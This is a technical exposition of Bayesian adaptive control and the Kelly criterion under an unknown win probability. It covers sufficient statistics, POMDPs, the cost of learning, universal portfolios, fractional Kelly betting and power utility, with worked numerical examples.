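f_N(c, m, n) = min over v of { p_{m,n} [b(ac + v + 1)² + f_{N−1}(ac + v + 1, m + 1, n)] + (1 − p_{m,n}) [b(ac + v)² + f_{N−1}(ac + v, m, n + 1)] }.

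The first square bracket covers the case where the disturbance occurs, which has probability p_{m,n} given the record so far. The gauge then reads ac + v + 1, which adds b times the square of that reading to the cost. The remaining stages start from that reading with m increased by one. The second bracket covers the case where no disturbance occurs, so the gauge reads ac + v and n increases by one instead. The minimum is outside both brackets because the operator must choose v before knowing which case will occur.

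After 100 stages there are 101 possible pairs of counts, compared with about 10^30 possible sequences of disturbances. The counts can replace the sequence because θ is the same at every stage.

### The benefit of later learning

The value f_N already includes the benefit of what the operator will learn later. The terms f_{N−1}(…, m + 1, n) and f_{N−1}(…, m, n + 1) are the costs of continuing with two different records, and the operator will act differently in each case.

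A two-stage example shows the size of the benefit. Let a and b be 1, let V be 2, and let the gauge start at 0. Under the flat prior, the chance of a disturbance at the first stage is one half, and the best correction is −0.5. The next reading is 0.5 or −0.5, and the cost is 0.25 either way. If the disturbance came, the chance of another is 2/3, and the operator should aim for −0.83 before any second disturbance. If it did not come, the chance of one at the second stage is 1/3, and the operator should aim for −0.17. The last stage has an expected cost of 0.639 in both cases, so the total expected cost is 0.889.

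An operator who never updated would aim for −0.5 both times, at an expected cost of 1. One who knew θ from the start would have an expected cost of 0.625, averaged over the prior. A single observation therefore closes about 30% of the gap between these two costs.

Tesfatsion (1982), in *A Dual Approach to Bayesian Inference and Adaptive Control*, contrasts Bayesian dynamic programming with open-loop feedback methods, in which a controller revises its estimates after each observation but plans as if there will be no more observations. These methods need much less computation. In the example, such a controller would start with the same correction, because the limit V allows it to compensate later, but would expect a cost above 0.889. The two approaches can lead to different decisions when an early choice restricts later ones or affects what the controller will observe.

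Learning here is passive, meaning that the operator's corrections do not affect what there is to learn. The operator can recover the disturbance by subtracting au + v from the new reading, whatever the value of v.

### When can a summary replace the history?

Bellman and Kalaba describe the two counts as an example of a sufficient statistic, a summary that preserves all the evidence in the data about an unknown parameter. In dynamic programming, such a summary must determine, for any decision, the expected reward at the current stage and the probability of each possible next summary. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) defines an information state in this way and shows that ordinary backward induction then applies, with the information state in place of the physical state.

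The current probability of a disturbance, p_{m,n}, determines the expected cost of the current stage, but the operator also needs to know the record it came from, because that determines how much the next observation will change it. Under the flat prior, p_{m,n} is one half after one disturbance in two stages and also after 50 in 100. Another disturbance would raise it to 0.6 in the first case but only to 0.505 in the second.

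If the decision-maker sees the rewards, the history that the information state summarises must include them, because a reward may reveal something that the other observations do not.

Researchers used the recursion on posteriors for some years before anyone proved it in general. Furukawa (1970), in *Fundamental Theorems in a Bayes Controlled Process*, noted that earlier work on choosing between two gambles with unknown probabilities had relied on the recursion without proof. He proved that, with a finite number of stages, there is an optimal policy that depends on past outcomes only through the posterior.

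The best summary depends on what information is missing. If observations arrive late but are otherwise exact, *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) uses the last known state and the actions taken since. A reservoir manager who receives each water level two days late would need that level and the last two days' releases.

Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, describes linear systems with unknown coefficients and normally distributed noise. With a normal prior, the posterior for the coefficients stays normal, so its means, variances and covariances summarise the evidence, which takes 14 numbers for four coefficients. In other problems no short summary is exact, although Bellman and Kalaba pointed out that one may become nearly exact as observations accumulate, as the central limit theorem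 suggests.

### Hidden states that change

The unknown θ stays fixed, but a decision-maker may also have to track something hidden that changes, such as the wear inside a machine. A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) models this situation. The hidden state changes randomly from stage to stage, with known probabilities that depend only on its current value and the action. The decision-maker sees only a message whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) compares the decision-maker to a frog that jumps between lily pads in fog and is no longer certain which pad it is on.

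The information state is now the posterior over the hidden states, π, which gives each state i a probability π_i. A filter updates it in two steps. It first works out where the hidden state is likely to have moved, then uses Bayes' rule to take account of the message. After action a and message j,

new π_i is proportional to q_ij(a) × sum over k of π_k p_ki(a),

where p_ki(a) is the probability of moving from state k to state i, and q_ij(a) is the probability of message j in state i. Dividing by the total over all i makes the new probabilities add up to one.

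For example, a sound machine might have a 10% chance of being worn the next day, and once worn it stays worn until someone overhauls it. It makes one item a day, which is defective with probability 0.1 if the machine is sound and 0.5 if it is worn. The machine starts sound. By the first item, the chance that it is worn is 10%, and if that item is defective, the chance rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.09), or 36%. Another day of possible wear raises it to 42%, and a good second item then lowers it to 29%.

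If the good item comes first and the defective one second, the chance of wear ends at 47%. The counts are the same in either order, but a recent defect is stronger evidence about the machine's present condition than an older one, so the two counts are no longer enough.

The difference can change the decision. Suppose one day of production remains, and running the machine earns 10 if it is sound and 2 if it is worn, while an overhaul yields 7 for certain. If π is the chance of wear, running earns 10 − 8π on average, so the owner should overhaul the machine if π is above 0.375. The owner should therefore run it if the defective item came first and overhaul it if that item came second.

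With more stages left, the recursion averages over the possible messages:

V_N(π) = max over a of { r(π, a) + sum over j of P(j | π, a) V_{N−1}(π_j) },

where r(π, a) is the expected immediate reward, P(j | π, a) is the probability of message j, and π_j is the posterior after that message.

Even with two hidden states, π can take any value between 0 and 1, so a table can't list every value. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, showed how to represent the value function without such a table when there are finitely many states, actions and messages. A plan for the remaining stages specifies what to do after each possible series of messages. Its expected reward is an average of what it earns from each hidden state, weighted by the probabilities in π. With two hidden states, each plan's expected reward is a straight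 line in π, and the value function is the highest of these lines at each point. A computer can store the lines instead of a value for every π, although their number may grow quickly with the number of stages.

The highest of several straight lines is a convex function, so free information never lowers the value. When the chance of wear is 50%, the owner overhauls the machine and gets 7. If a free inspection first revealed its condition, the owner would run a sound machine and overhaul a worn one, earning 8.5 on average.

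Monahan credits Albert Shiryaev and Eugene Dynkin with the first studies of control when the state is not fully visible, and Charlotte Striebel with proving that the posterior is sufficient in a wide class of control problems. Åström (1965) formulated a finite-stage version at about the same time in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Yuškevič (1976) extended the reduction to very general state and action spaces in *Reduction of a Markov decision model with incomplete information*, but still assumed that the initial distribution is known.

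Monahan describes problems with unknown parameters as only indirectly related to POMDPs, because a POMDP assumes that every probability is known and only the current state is hidden. Åström connects the two by treating an unknown parameter as a hidden state. If the parameter is constant, the hidden state never changes, and if it drifts, the model includes the drift. The distinction still matters for computation, because Smallwood and Sondik's method needs finitely many hidden states and so applies to an unknown parameter θ only if θ is limited to a finite set of values.

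Other unknowns can enter the state too. Bellman and Kalaba (1958), in *On communication processes involving learning and random duration*, applied dynamic programming to communication with incomplete information. When the duration of a process is random, the recursion can weight the value of continuing by the probability of another stage. If that probability is itself unknown, the number of stages so far is evidence about it and becomes part of the state. Kalaba (1959), in *Some aspects of adaptive control processes*, considered a controller who only partly knows the objective.

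### The need for a prior

A common criticism of this approach is that it requires a prior, which the recursion can't supply. As with the bent coin, two people with different priors can disagree widely after a few observations. More evidence usually reduces the disagreement, but it can't correct a prior that rules out the truth. Someone who starts certain that θ is at most 0.5 will never conclude that it is 0.6.

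The rest of the statistical model has to be right as well. Tesfatsion accepts that an investor who is unsure of the model should in principle put a prior on the possible models too, but notes that this can make the calculation prohibitively long. Tesfatsion instead proposes criterion filtering, which needs less calculation. In the simplest version, the investor works out how much utility each action would have produced with each past outcome, then averages these figures with a prior estimate that counts as one more outcome. For an event that either happens or doesn't, this gives the same decision as Bayes' rule with a beta prior worth a single observation. The investor still needs a prior, but it is an estimate of expected utility instead of a distribution over θ.

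Bellman and Kalaba remark in a footnote that Bayes' rule is reasonable but not the only possible way to update. Their recursion can run with any rule that turns the old record and a new observation into a new estimate. But with a rule other than Bayes', the result may no longer be the cost the decision-maker should expect.

If the operator in the two-stage example uses the raw frequency of disturbances as their probability after the first stage, then the operator is certain of another disturbance after seeing one, and certain of none after seeing none. The recursion therefore assigns the last stage a cost of zero and forecasts a total of 0.25, but the expected cost of these decisions under the operator's initial flat prior is 0.917. This is lower than the expected cost of 1 from never updating, but higher than the 0.889 from Bayes' rule, where the forecast matches the expected cost under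 the prior.

A decision-maker who distrusts any single prior could keep a set of priors, although this can make the recursion fail. Another option is to use no probabilities. In *Approximate Information States for Worst-case Control of Uncertain Systems* (2022), the information state is the set of hidden states still compatible with the observations, and the controller minimises the worst possible cost. This requires no prior, but it can prevent learning from frequencies. Even after a hundred disturbances in a row, an operator who considers only the worst case must allow for both possibilities at the next stage, and with one stage left would still aim for −0.5.

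## How should a gambler bet while still learning the chance of winning?

A gambler who wants the highest expected log-growth but doesn't know the chance of winning should bet the Kelly fraction for the current estimate of that chance. Browne and Whitt (1996), in *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*, proved this for repeated even-money bets. The result follows in a few lines from the recursion on wealth and counts.

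Suppose every bet pays even money and wins with the same unknown chance θ. The gambler has a prior over θ and has seen m wins and n losses. Write p_{m,n} for the posterior mean of θ, which is also the probability that the next bet wins. The gambler may back either side, so the share f runs from −1 to 1, and a negative f means a stake on a loss. With N bets left,

F_N(x, m, n) = max over f of [p_{m,n} F_{N−1}(x + fx, m + 1, n) + (1 − p_{m,n}) F_{N−1}(x − fx, m, n + 1)],

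and with none left, F_0(x, m, n) = ln x.

Now suppose that F_{N−1}(x, m, n) = ln x + C_{N−1}(m, n) for every level of wealth and every record, where C_{N−1} doesn't depend on wealth. Substituting this gives

F_N(x, m, n) = ln x + max over f of [p_{m,n} ln(1 + f) + (1 − p_{m,n}) ln(1 − f)] + p_{m,n} C_{N−1}(m + 1, n) + (1 − p_{m,n}) C_{N−1}(m, n + 1).

The last two terms don't contain f. The bracket is the same as for a known chance, with p_{m,n} in place of p, so the best share is 2p_{m,n} − 1. Its maximum is L(p_{m,n}), where L(p) = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) now holds below one half as well, because the gambler can back a loss. The value therefore keeps the form ln x + C_N(m, n), with C_0 = 0 and

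C_N(m, n) = L(p_{m,n}) + p_{m,n} C_{N−1}(m + 1, n) + (1 − p_{m,n}) C_{N−1}(m, n + 1).

The argument requires that the gambler sees every result whatever the stake, since otherwise f would affect the later terms. It also relies on the logarithm to separate wealth from the rest, but it doesn't require a beta prior.

### The same bet, but a different value

Certainty equivalence means acting as if θ were known to equal its posterior mean. Here it gives the right stake but the wrong expected growth. A gambler with a flat prior who took θ to be exactly one half would expect no growth, however many bets remained. The recursion gives a positive value because the gambler will learn from earlier bets and can then bet on whichever side looks better.

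For example, a gambler with a flat prior should stake nothing after either one win and one loss or 50 wins and 50 losses. But the next two bets together are worth 0.0201 nats in the first case and only 0.00005 in the second, because the gambler has much less to learn from the next result after the longer record. The gambler would need to look ahead when deciding whether to pay to enter the game, but not when choosing a stake during play.

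### Three bets from a flat prior

With three bets and a flat prior, the gambler's decisions are as follows.

| Record so far | Chance that the next bet wins | Best stake | Expected log-growth of that bet (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | Nothing | 0 |
| One win | 2/3 | 1/3 on a win | 0.0566 |
| One loss | 1/3 | 1/3 on a loss | 0.0566 |
| Two wins | 3/4 | 1/2 on a win | 0.1308 |
| One of each | 1/2 | Nothing | 0 |
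| Two losses | 1/4 | 1/2 on a loss | 0.1308 |

The first bet is worth nothing on its own, and the second adds 0.0566 nats whichever way the first one went. The third adds 0.1308 nats if the first two results agree, which happens with probability 2/3, and nothing otherwise, so it adds 0.0872 nats on average. The total is 0.1438 nats, so a gambler with $1 should be willing to pay up to 13 cents to enter this game.

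Three wins in a row turn $1 into 1 × 4/3 × 3/2 = $2, and so do three losses. Every other sequence leaves 67 cents. In each case, final wealth is 2³ times the probability that the gambler gave to the sequence beforehand. Under the flat prior, three wins have probability 1/4, and each mixed sequence has probability 1/12.

The rule holds because staking the Kelly fraction on an even-money bet has the same effect as splitting all one's wealth between the two outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Each bet then multiplies wealth by twice the probability of the outcome that occurred. These probabilities are conditional on the earlier outcomes, so their product is the probability of the whole sequence.

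### Any kind of dependence

The same rule explains why the gambler in the card game always finished with $2.67. Two red and two black cards can come in six equally likely orders, and 2⁴/6 is about 2.67. The cards and the coin of unknown bias depend on their past in different ways, but the calculation uses only the probability of each sequence.

Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, give the general form. Let w_t be the highest expected log-return in round t, given everything that has happened before it. Then, for returns with any joint distribution,

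highest expected log-wealth after N rounds = ln x + E[w_1] + E[w_2] + … + E[w_N].

For even-money bets, w_t is ln 2 minus the entropy of X_t, the result of bet t, given the earlier results. These conditional entropies add up to the entropy of the whole sequence, so the sum is N ln 2 − H(X_1, …, X_N). In the three-bet game, the entropy is 1.9356 nats, and 3 ln 2 − 1.9356 is again 0.1438.

Ferguson and Gilstein had already shown that maximising each round's expected log-return is optimal however the rounds depend on one another. Algoet and Cover extended Breiman's long-run comparison to the same setting, showing that a rival who uses the same information can't keep pulling ahead of the log-optimal investor at an exponential rate.

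They also consider a stationary market, meaning one whose statistical pattern doesn't change over time. The investor doesn't know which of several possible patterns governs it, as when betting on a coin of unknown bias. The investor may never identify the pattern for certain, but wealth still grows at the same long-run rate as if the investor had known it from the start.

### The cost of learning

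A gambler who knew θ before the first bet would expect L(θ) nats of log-growth from each bet. The average of L(θ) over the flat prior is ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.1931 nats, which gives 0.5794 nats over three bets. A gambler who has to learn θ expects 0.1438 nats from the same three bets. The difference, 0.4356 nats, is the expected log-growth lost because θ is unknown at the start.

This cost equals the mutual information between θ and the three results. The informed gambler ends with 2³ times the probability of the sequence given θ, and the learner ends with 2³ times its probability averaged over the prior. The logarithm of the ratio of their fortunes is therefore

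ln [P(sequence | θ) / P(sequence)],

and the expected value of this logarithm is, by definition, the mutual information. It can also be calculated as the entropy of the sequence minus its average entropy once θ is known, 1.9356 − 1.5 = 0.4356. Being told θ is a tip about all the races at once, and Kelly's formula prices it like any other tip at fair odds.

The three bets contribute 0.1931, 0.1365 and 0.1059 nats to the cost. Each bet costs less than the one before it, and the decline continues in longer games:

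| Number of bets | Expected log-growth if told θ | Expected log-growth while learning | Cost of learning | Cost per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 3 | 0.579 | 0.144 | 0.436 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 19.3 | 17.4 | 1.90 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 193.1 | 190.1 | 3.04 | 0.003 |

Having to learn the chance of winning reduces total log growth by an amount that increases only with the logarithm of the number of bets. The growth curve is almost flat near the best stake, so a small error in the estimate p_{m,n} of the true chance θ reduces growth by an amount proportional to the square of the error, about (p_{m,n} − θ)²/(2θ(1 − θ)). After k results, the average squared error is about θ(1 − θ)/k, so the factor θ(1 − θ) cancels and the expected loss on the next bet is about 1/(2k), whatever the true chance is. These losses add up to roughly half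 the logarithm of the number of bets, so the average loss per bet shrinks to zero as the number of bets increases.

The learner keeps falling further behind the informed gambler, even though the cost per bet shrinks toward zero. After 1,000 bets, a cost of 3.04 nats corresponds to a fortune about 21 times smaller than the informed gambler's. The cost is also large relative to the gains from a small edge. If θ is 0.6, the informed gambler's expected gain from 100 bets is 2.01 nats, compared with only about 0.41 for a learner with a flat prior. Over 1,000 bets, the figures are 20.1 and 17.4.

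### Learning in continuous time

Browne and Whitt also study a continuous-time version, in which the gambler adjusts the stake at every moment and the results follow a Brownian motion, a path driven by continuous random noise. In this version, the growth lost to learning has a short formula. Suppose each dollar staked earns an unknown average rate μ, with noise variance s² per unit of time. The prior for μ is normal with variance c, and the gambler may borrow and bet on either side without limit.

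If the gambler keeps a multiple f of wealth at stake, log-wealth grows at an average rate of fμ − f²s²/2. With a posterior mean of μ̂, the best multiple is μ̂/s², and an error in the estimate lowers the growth rate by (μ − μ̂)²/(2s²). The expected squared error at time t is the posterior variance, cs²/(s² + ct). The expected loss of growth at that time is therefore c/(2(s² + ct)), and adding this up from time 0 to a horizon T gives

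cost of learning = (1/2) ln(1 + cT/s²).

For example, an investor might trade a stock whose yearly return has a standard deviation of 20%, with a prior on its average return that has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Then s² = 0.04 and c = 0.0025, so the evidence counts as much as the prior after s²/c = 16 years. Learning costs 0.35 nats over those 16 years, equivalent to losing 29% of final wealth, and another 0.35 nats over the next 32 years. Returns are so noisy compared with their average that an investor may spend most of a working life learning whether a stock is worth holding.

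### Betting without a probability model

So far the learner has assumed that one fixed θ governs every bet. Cover (1991), in *Universal Portfolios*, assumes nothing about how the results arise. The investor aims to do nearly as well as the best constant rebalanced portfolio, which nobody can identify until all the results are known. A constant rebalanced portfolio divides wealth among the assets in fixed proportions, which the investor restores after every round.

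Cover's rule works as if the investor gave equal amounts of money to many imaginary managers, each of whom keeps to a different fixed division. At any time, the investor's portfolio is the average of the managers' portfolios, weighted by how much money each now has, so successful divisions gain weight. The investor's wealth is always the average wealth of all the managers. One manager will have used nearly the best division, and if wealth grows exponentially, that manager and the few with similar divisions account for most of the average.

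For the even-money bet, a manager who always puts a share b on a win and the rest on a loss has 2^(m+n) b^m (1 − b)^n dollars after m wins and n losses. The weighted average of b is therefore

∫ b^(m+1) (1 − b)^n db / ∫ b^m (1 − b)^n db = (m + 1)/(m + n + 2).

This is the posterior mean under a flat prior, so Cover's rule is the same as the Bayesian gambler's. The equal amounts given to the managers serve as a prior here, although Cover calls putting a probability distribution over possible market distributions a trap.

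The difference is that the guarantee holds for every sequence, not just on average. *Beating the Best Constant Rebalancing Portfolio in Long-Term Investment* (Lam, 2025) gives this guarantee for two assets. After N rounds, log-wealth is at most ln(N + 1) below that of the best fixed division. For the even-money bet, a run of N wins produces exactly this shortfall, since the best fixed division yields 2^N dollars and Cover's rule yields 2^N/(N + 1). Giving more money to managers with extreme divisions, as a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior would, lowers the bound to ½ ln(N + 1) + ln 2. Over 100 bets, the bound falls from 4.6 nats to 3.0.

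After 60 wins and 40 losses, a gambler who staked 20% of their current money on every bet has $7.49 for each dollar they started with. Cover's rule leaves 91 cents, because its early bets relied on weak evidence and were sometimes on the wrong side. The version with the better worst-case guarantee leaves 60 cents.

Cover tested the rule on pairs of New York stocks over the 22 years to 1985. Iroquois Brands' price grew by a factor of 8.9 and Kin Ark's by 4.1. Holding 55% in the first and 45% in the second, with daily rebalancing, would have multiplied wealth by 73.6, while the universal portfolio multiplied it by 38.7. The universal portfolio beat both stocks because their large, separate swings let a rebalancing investor repeatedly sell after rises and buy after falls. But Cover chose these stocks for their volatility and ignored trading costs, which would be considerable with daily rebalancing.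 With IBM and Coca-Cola, whose prices moved closely together, the universal portfolio barely beat the stocks themselves.

The best fixed division can also be a poor benchmark. If wins and losses alternate, it earns nothing, and the universal portfolio turns $1 into 12 cents after 100 bets. Lam instead runs a separate universal portfolio for each position in a repeating cycle, such as each day of the week. With a cycle of two, one portfolio is used for all the wins and the other for all the losses, and $1 grows to 2^100/51² dollars, or about $4.9 × 10^26. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the bound on the shortfall is multiplied by the length of the cycle. In tests on 6,798 days of market data, Lam's strategy beat Cover's for every cycle length tried, and for some lengths it also beat the best fixed division. An investor, though, would have to choose the length without knowing these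 results.

### What a wrong belief costs

Barron and Cover, in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information* (1988), limit the damage from a mistaken belief. If returns follow the distribution F and the investor chooses the portfolio that would be best for G, the expected log-growth lost in one round is at most the relative entropy

D(F‖G) = expected value, under F, of ln(f/g),

where f and g are the probabilities or densities that F and G assign to the outcome. The loss can be smaller, and it is zero if both distributions recommend the same portfolio. For an even-money bet, the loss equals the bound.

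Suppose the true chance of winning is 0.6. A gambler who is sure it is 0.7 stakes 40% and loses 0.0226 nats per bet relative to the Kelly gambler, slightly more than the Kelly gambler's entire growth rate. One who is sure it is 0.5 doesn't bet and loses 0.0201. One who is sure it is 0.8 stakes 60% and loses 0.105, about five times the loss from not betting.

Barron and Cover also prove the bound for a whole sequence of rounds, where F and G become distributions over sequences, so it covers a gambler who learns from a poorly chosen prior. If the prior gives a probability of at least 10% to the true value of θ, the gambler's probability for any sequence is at least a tenth of the informed gambler's. The gambler's final wealth is therefore at least a tenth of the informed gambler's, and the total loss in log wealth is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, however long the betting goes on.

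The growth given up has no such limit when the prior rules out the true θ. A gambler who is certain that θ is at most 0.5, when it is really 0.6, starts by betting on losses and gradually reduces the stake towards zero. Once the stake is close to zero, the gambler gives up about 0.02 nats of growth on every bet.

Which prior works better depends on how well it matches the bets people actually face. After 60 wins and 40 losses, a gambler who started from Beta(50, 50), the firm belief that the coin is nearly fair, has $1.93, while one who started from a flat prior has 91 cents. After 80 wins and 20 losses, the first gambler has about $6,900 and the second has $23 million. Most real betting markets don't offer even-money bets that win 80% of the time, so a firm prior near the market's odds is usually more sensible.

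### Why do practitioners bet less?

Many gamblers and investors stake only a fixed part of the Kelly fraction, often a half or a third, a practice called fractional Kelly betting. This makes results less variable, and it can also allow for error in the probability used in the formula, which the gambler can only estimate.

Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, argue that bettors should reduce their stakes to allow for errors in the estimated chance of winning. In simulations and on tennis betting data, their reduced stakes did better than the ordinary Kelly formula. To see why, suppose the true chance of winning an even-money bet is 0.6, and a gambler estimates it as 0.5 half the time and 0.7 half the time. The estimate is right on average, but the Kelly stake is either nothing or 40% of the gambler's money, and the average log-growth is −0.001 nats per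 bet. Halving every stake raises this to +0.010, because the gambler then either bets nothing or bets 20%, which is the best stake for a true chance of 0.6.

*Never Go Full Kelly*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, offers a rule of thumb based on this work. The gambler stakes r²/(1 + r²) of the Kelly fraction, where r is the estimated edge divided by its standard error. Seven wins in 12 bets give a raw frequency of 58%, a Kelly stake of 16.7% and an r of about 0.59, so the rule cuts the stake to 4.3%. After 60 wins in 100 bets, it would cut a 20% stake only to 16%.

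But doesn't the recursion say that a gambler should bet the full Kelly fraction even when θ is uncertain? In the comments on *Never Go Full Kelly*, a reader called Abram objects on these grounds: the probability of winning already includes the uncertainty, so the stake shouldn't be reduced for it a second time. The mathematics is on Abram's side. For a given stake f, the expected log-growth is

E[θ ln(1 + f) + (1 − θ) ln(1 − f)],

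which is linear in θ. Only the mean of θ survives the averaging, and its spread drops out.

For example, suppose the gambler's estimate is 0.7 and the true chance is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8. The full Kelly stake of 40% has an expected log-growth of 0.082 nats. Halving the stake lowers this to 0.061 nats, although the gambler is just as unsure as in the previous example.

The disagreement is about what to hold fixed. Baker and McHale fix the true chance and average over the estimates a gambler might form. Abram fixes the gambler's information and averages over possible values of the true chance, and calls the other approach a "God's-eye view" that no actual gambler can take. The post's author agrees that the two calculations give different answers. Abram's calculation seems right for choosing a stake, because the gambler knows the evidence but not the true chance. Abram doesn't defend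 full Kelly betting in general, though, and thinks its stakes are too high for other reasons.

Baker and McHale's advice can still be right for people who put raw frequencies into the formula, because a raw frequency is not a posterior mean. With a Beta(a, a) prior and N results, the Kelly stake at the posterior mean is N/(N + 2a) times the stake at the raw frequency. The Bayesian gambler therefore also reduces the stake, but by less as evidence accumulates. A full Kelly bettor who started from about Beta(17.5, 17.5) would stake 4.3% after 12 bets when the raw frequency gives 16.7%. A permanent half-Kelly rule is harder to justify on this ground, since it makes the same reduction after ten thousand results as after ten.

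The same disagreement affects attempts to choose a better estimator. *Modified Kelly Criteria* uses statistical decision theory to derive stakes that are below the ordinary Kelly fraction in every case studied. These stakes vary markedly with the loss function, which is the penalty assigned to each possible error. But a gambler who maximises expected log-growth has already chosen lost log-growth as the loss function, and minimising its expected value gives the Kelly fraction at the posterior mean.

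### Evidence in the odds

The odds are evidence about the chance of winning, since other bettors may know something the gambler doesn't. Morse shows that using this evidence can produce fractional Kelly betting exactly. Let p be the gambler's own probability and q the one implied by the market price. The Kelly stake is (p − q)/(1 − q). If the gambler replaces p with the weighted average kp + (1 − k)q, the stake becomes k(p − q)/(1 − q), which is k times the original.

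The example in *Never Go Full Kelly* is the 2020 US presidential election. Betting markets gave Joe Biden about a 60% chance of winning, and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave him about 90%. Someone who fully believed the forecast should have staked 75% of their wealth. Someone who trusted the forecast and the market equally would have put Biden's chance at 75% and staked 37.5%, which is the full Kelly fraction for their belief after taking the market price into account.

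### Recent work

Practitioners still treat doubt about a probability as a reason to reduce the stake. In the practitioner's notebook *Bayesian Kelly Criterion*, Lefler (2026) warns that a strategy that won 58% of its last 12 trades might have a true success rate anywhere from 40% to 75%. That is a good reason not to use 58%, but the width of the range doesn't by itself determine the stake. With a flat prior, the posterior mean would be 57%, and with a Beta(50, 50) prior it would be 51%.

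In *Underbetting the Market* (2025), Grant and Johnstone use the idea to explain why shares have historically earned so much more than bonds. They suggest that investors who doubt their own forecasts buy fewer shares, which keeps prices low and later returns high. In their simulation, an investor can earn a safe 5% per round or buy a bet that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if it wins. The investor believes the probability of winning is 0.6. The full Kelly stake is 15.8% of wealth, and a cautious investor stakes 30% of that.

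If the belief is right, the full stake yields 0.060 nats per round and the cautious one 0.055. If the true probability is 0.525, the full stake yields 0.037 and the cautious one 0.048. This investor therefore loses more growth from overconfidence than from caution. However, at 0.525 the bet's expected return equals the safe return of 5%, so the best stake is zero and any reduction helps.

An investor who considers both probabilities equally likely puts the chance of winning at their average, 0.5625, rather than 0.6. The Kelly stake at 0.5625 is 7.9%, half the original. The doubt justifies a smaller bet because it lowers the average probability. If the doubt were symmetric around 0.6, the stake would not change.

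In practice, estimates are often more likely to be too high than too low, because people bet when their estimates look favourable. Chu, Wu and Swartz, in *Modified Kelly Criterion JSM Poster*, note that sports bettors often overestimate their chances. Suppose a gambler examines 1,000 fair even-money bets, each with a record of 12 results. About 194 will show eight or more wins by luck alone. A gambler who puts these frequencies into the Kelly formula will stake at least a third of their wealth each time and lose at least 0.059 nats per bet on average. A gambler who looked at all 1,000 records together would see that they vary no more than fair coins do, adopt a prior concentrated near one half, and stake almost nothing.

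## Does the split survive when the goal is not log-growth?

A gambler may want to maximise the expected value of some other function of final wealth, U(x), which economists call a utility function. The recursion on wealth and counts still works, with F_N now the highest expected utility with N bets left and U(x) replacing ln x when no bets are left. But the best stake may now depend on how many bets remain, which it never did for the logarithm, so a valid recursion doesn't guarantee that the problem splits into separate bets. The recursion itself can fail for goals other than expected utility of final wealth.

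The natural family to try is power utility, U(x) = x^h/h, where h is below one and not zero. Subtracting the constant 1/h changes no decision, and (x^h − 1)/h approaches ln x as h approaches zero, so logarithmic utility serves as the h = 0 case. A lower h means more caution. Someone with h = 1/2 accepts an even chance of doubling or halving their wealth, someone with logarithmic utility is indifferent to it, and someone with h = −1, whose utility is −1/x, refuses it.

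### A known chance of winning

With one even-money bet left and a known chance p of winning, the gambler maximises

(x^h/h) × [p(1 + f)^h + (1 − p)(1 − f)^h].

Wealth comes out in front as a factor, where for the logarithm it came out as a separate term. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 + f)/(1 − f) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/(1−h)).

Write A(p) for the value of the square bracket at this stake, which works out at

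A(p) = 2^h [p^(1/(1−h)) + (1 − p)^(1/(1−h))]^(1−h)

if p is at least one half. With two bets left, the value of the second is A(p) whether the first wins or loses, so it multiplies the whole expression and leaves the best stake alone. By induction,

F_N(x) = (x^h/h) A(p)^N,

and the gambler stakes the same share of wealth every time. For p = 0.6, the three goals compare as follows.

| Goal | Share staked | Expected log-growth per bet (nats) | Sure gain per bet that the gambler values equally |
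|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1/2 | 0.385 | 0.001 | 4.0% |
| Logarithm | 0.200 | 0.020 | 2.0% |
| h = −1 | 0.101 | 0.015 | 1.0% |

The gambler with h = 1/2 stakes almost 0.39, the critical share at which long-run growth falls to zero. The gambler with h = −1 stakes about half the Kelly fraction, so this goal is one reason for half-Kelly betting that is unrelated to doubts about p.

Browne and Whitt report Bellman and Kalaba's result that only power and logarithmic utilities make a fixed share optimal in this way. A calculation with a small edge shows why. If p is just above one half, the best share is approximately (2p − 1)/R, where R = −xU''(x)/U'(x) is relative risk aversion. This share is the same at every level of wealth only if R is constant, and the only utilities with constant R are the powers, for which R = 1 − h, and the logarithm, for which R = 1.

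Economists reached similar conclusions about investment a decade later. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, credits Jan Mossin (1968) and Paul Samuelson (1969) with showing that an investor with power utility should keep the same mix of assets in every period if returns are independent from one period to the next. Nils Hakansson showed in 1971 that with logarithmic utility, the investor can look one period ahead even if returns are dependent. Merton, in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection Under Uncertainty*, the companion to Samuelson's 1969 paper, worked in continuous time and also let the investor spend money along the way. If a share has a known average return μ and variance s² per year, and cash earns r, Merton's rule is to hold

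(μ − r)/((1 − h)s²)

of one's wealth in the share, however long the horizon.

### Learning makes the bets interact

When the gambler has to learn the chance of winning, the value keeps the form (x^h/h) K_N(m, n), but the later bets are no longer worth the same after a win as after a loss. With p_{m,n} again the chance of a win after m wins and n losses, the Bellman equation for K is

K_N(m, n) = best over f of [p_{m,n} K_{N−1}(m + 1, n)(1 + f)^h + (1 − p_{m,n}) K_{N−1}(m, n + 1)(1 − f)^h],

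where "best" means the largest value if h is positive and the smallest if h is negative, because of the division by h. The value of later bets now multiplies each outcome of the current bet instead of being added to it, so it affects the stake:

(1 + f)/(1 − f) = [p_{m,n} K_{N−1}(m + 1, n) / ((1 − p_{m,n}) K_{N−1}(m, n + 1))]^(1/(1−h)).

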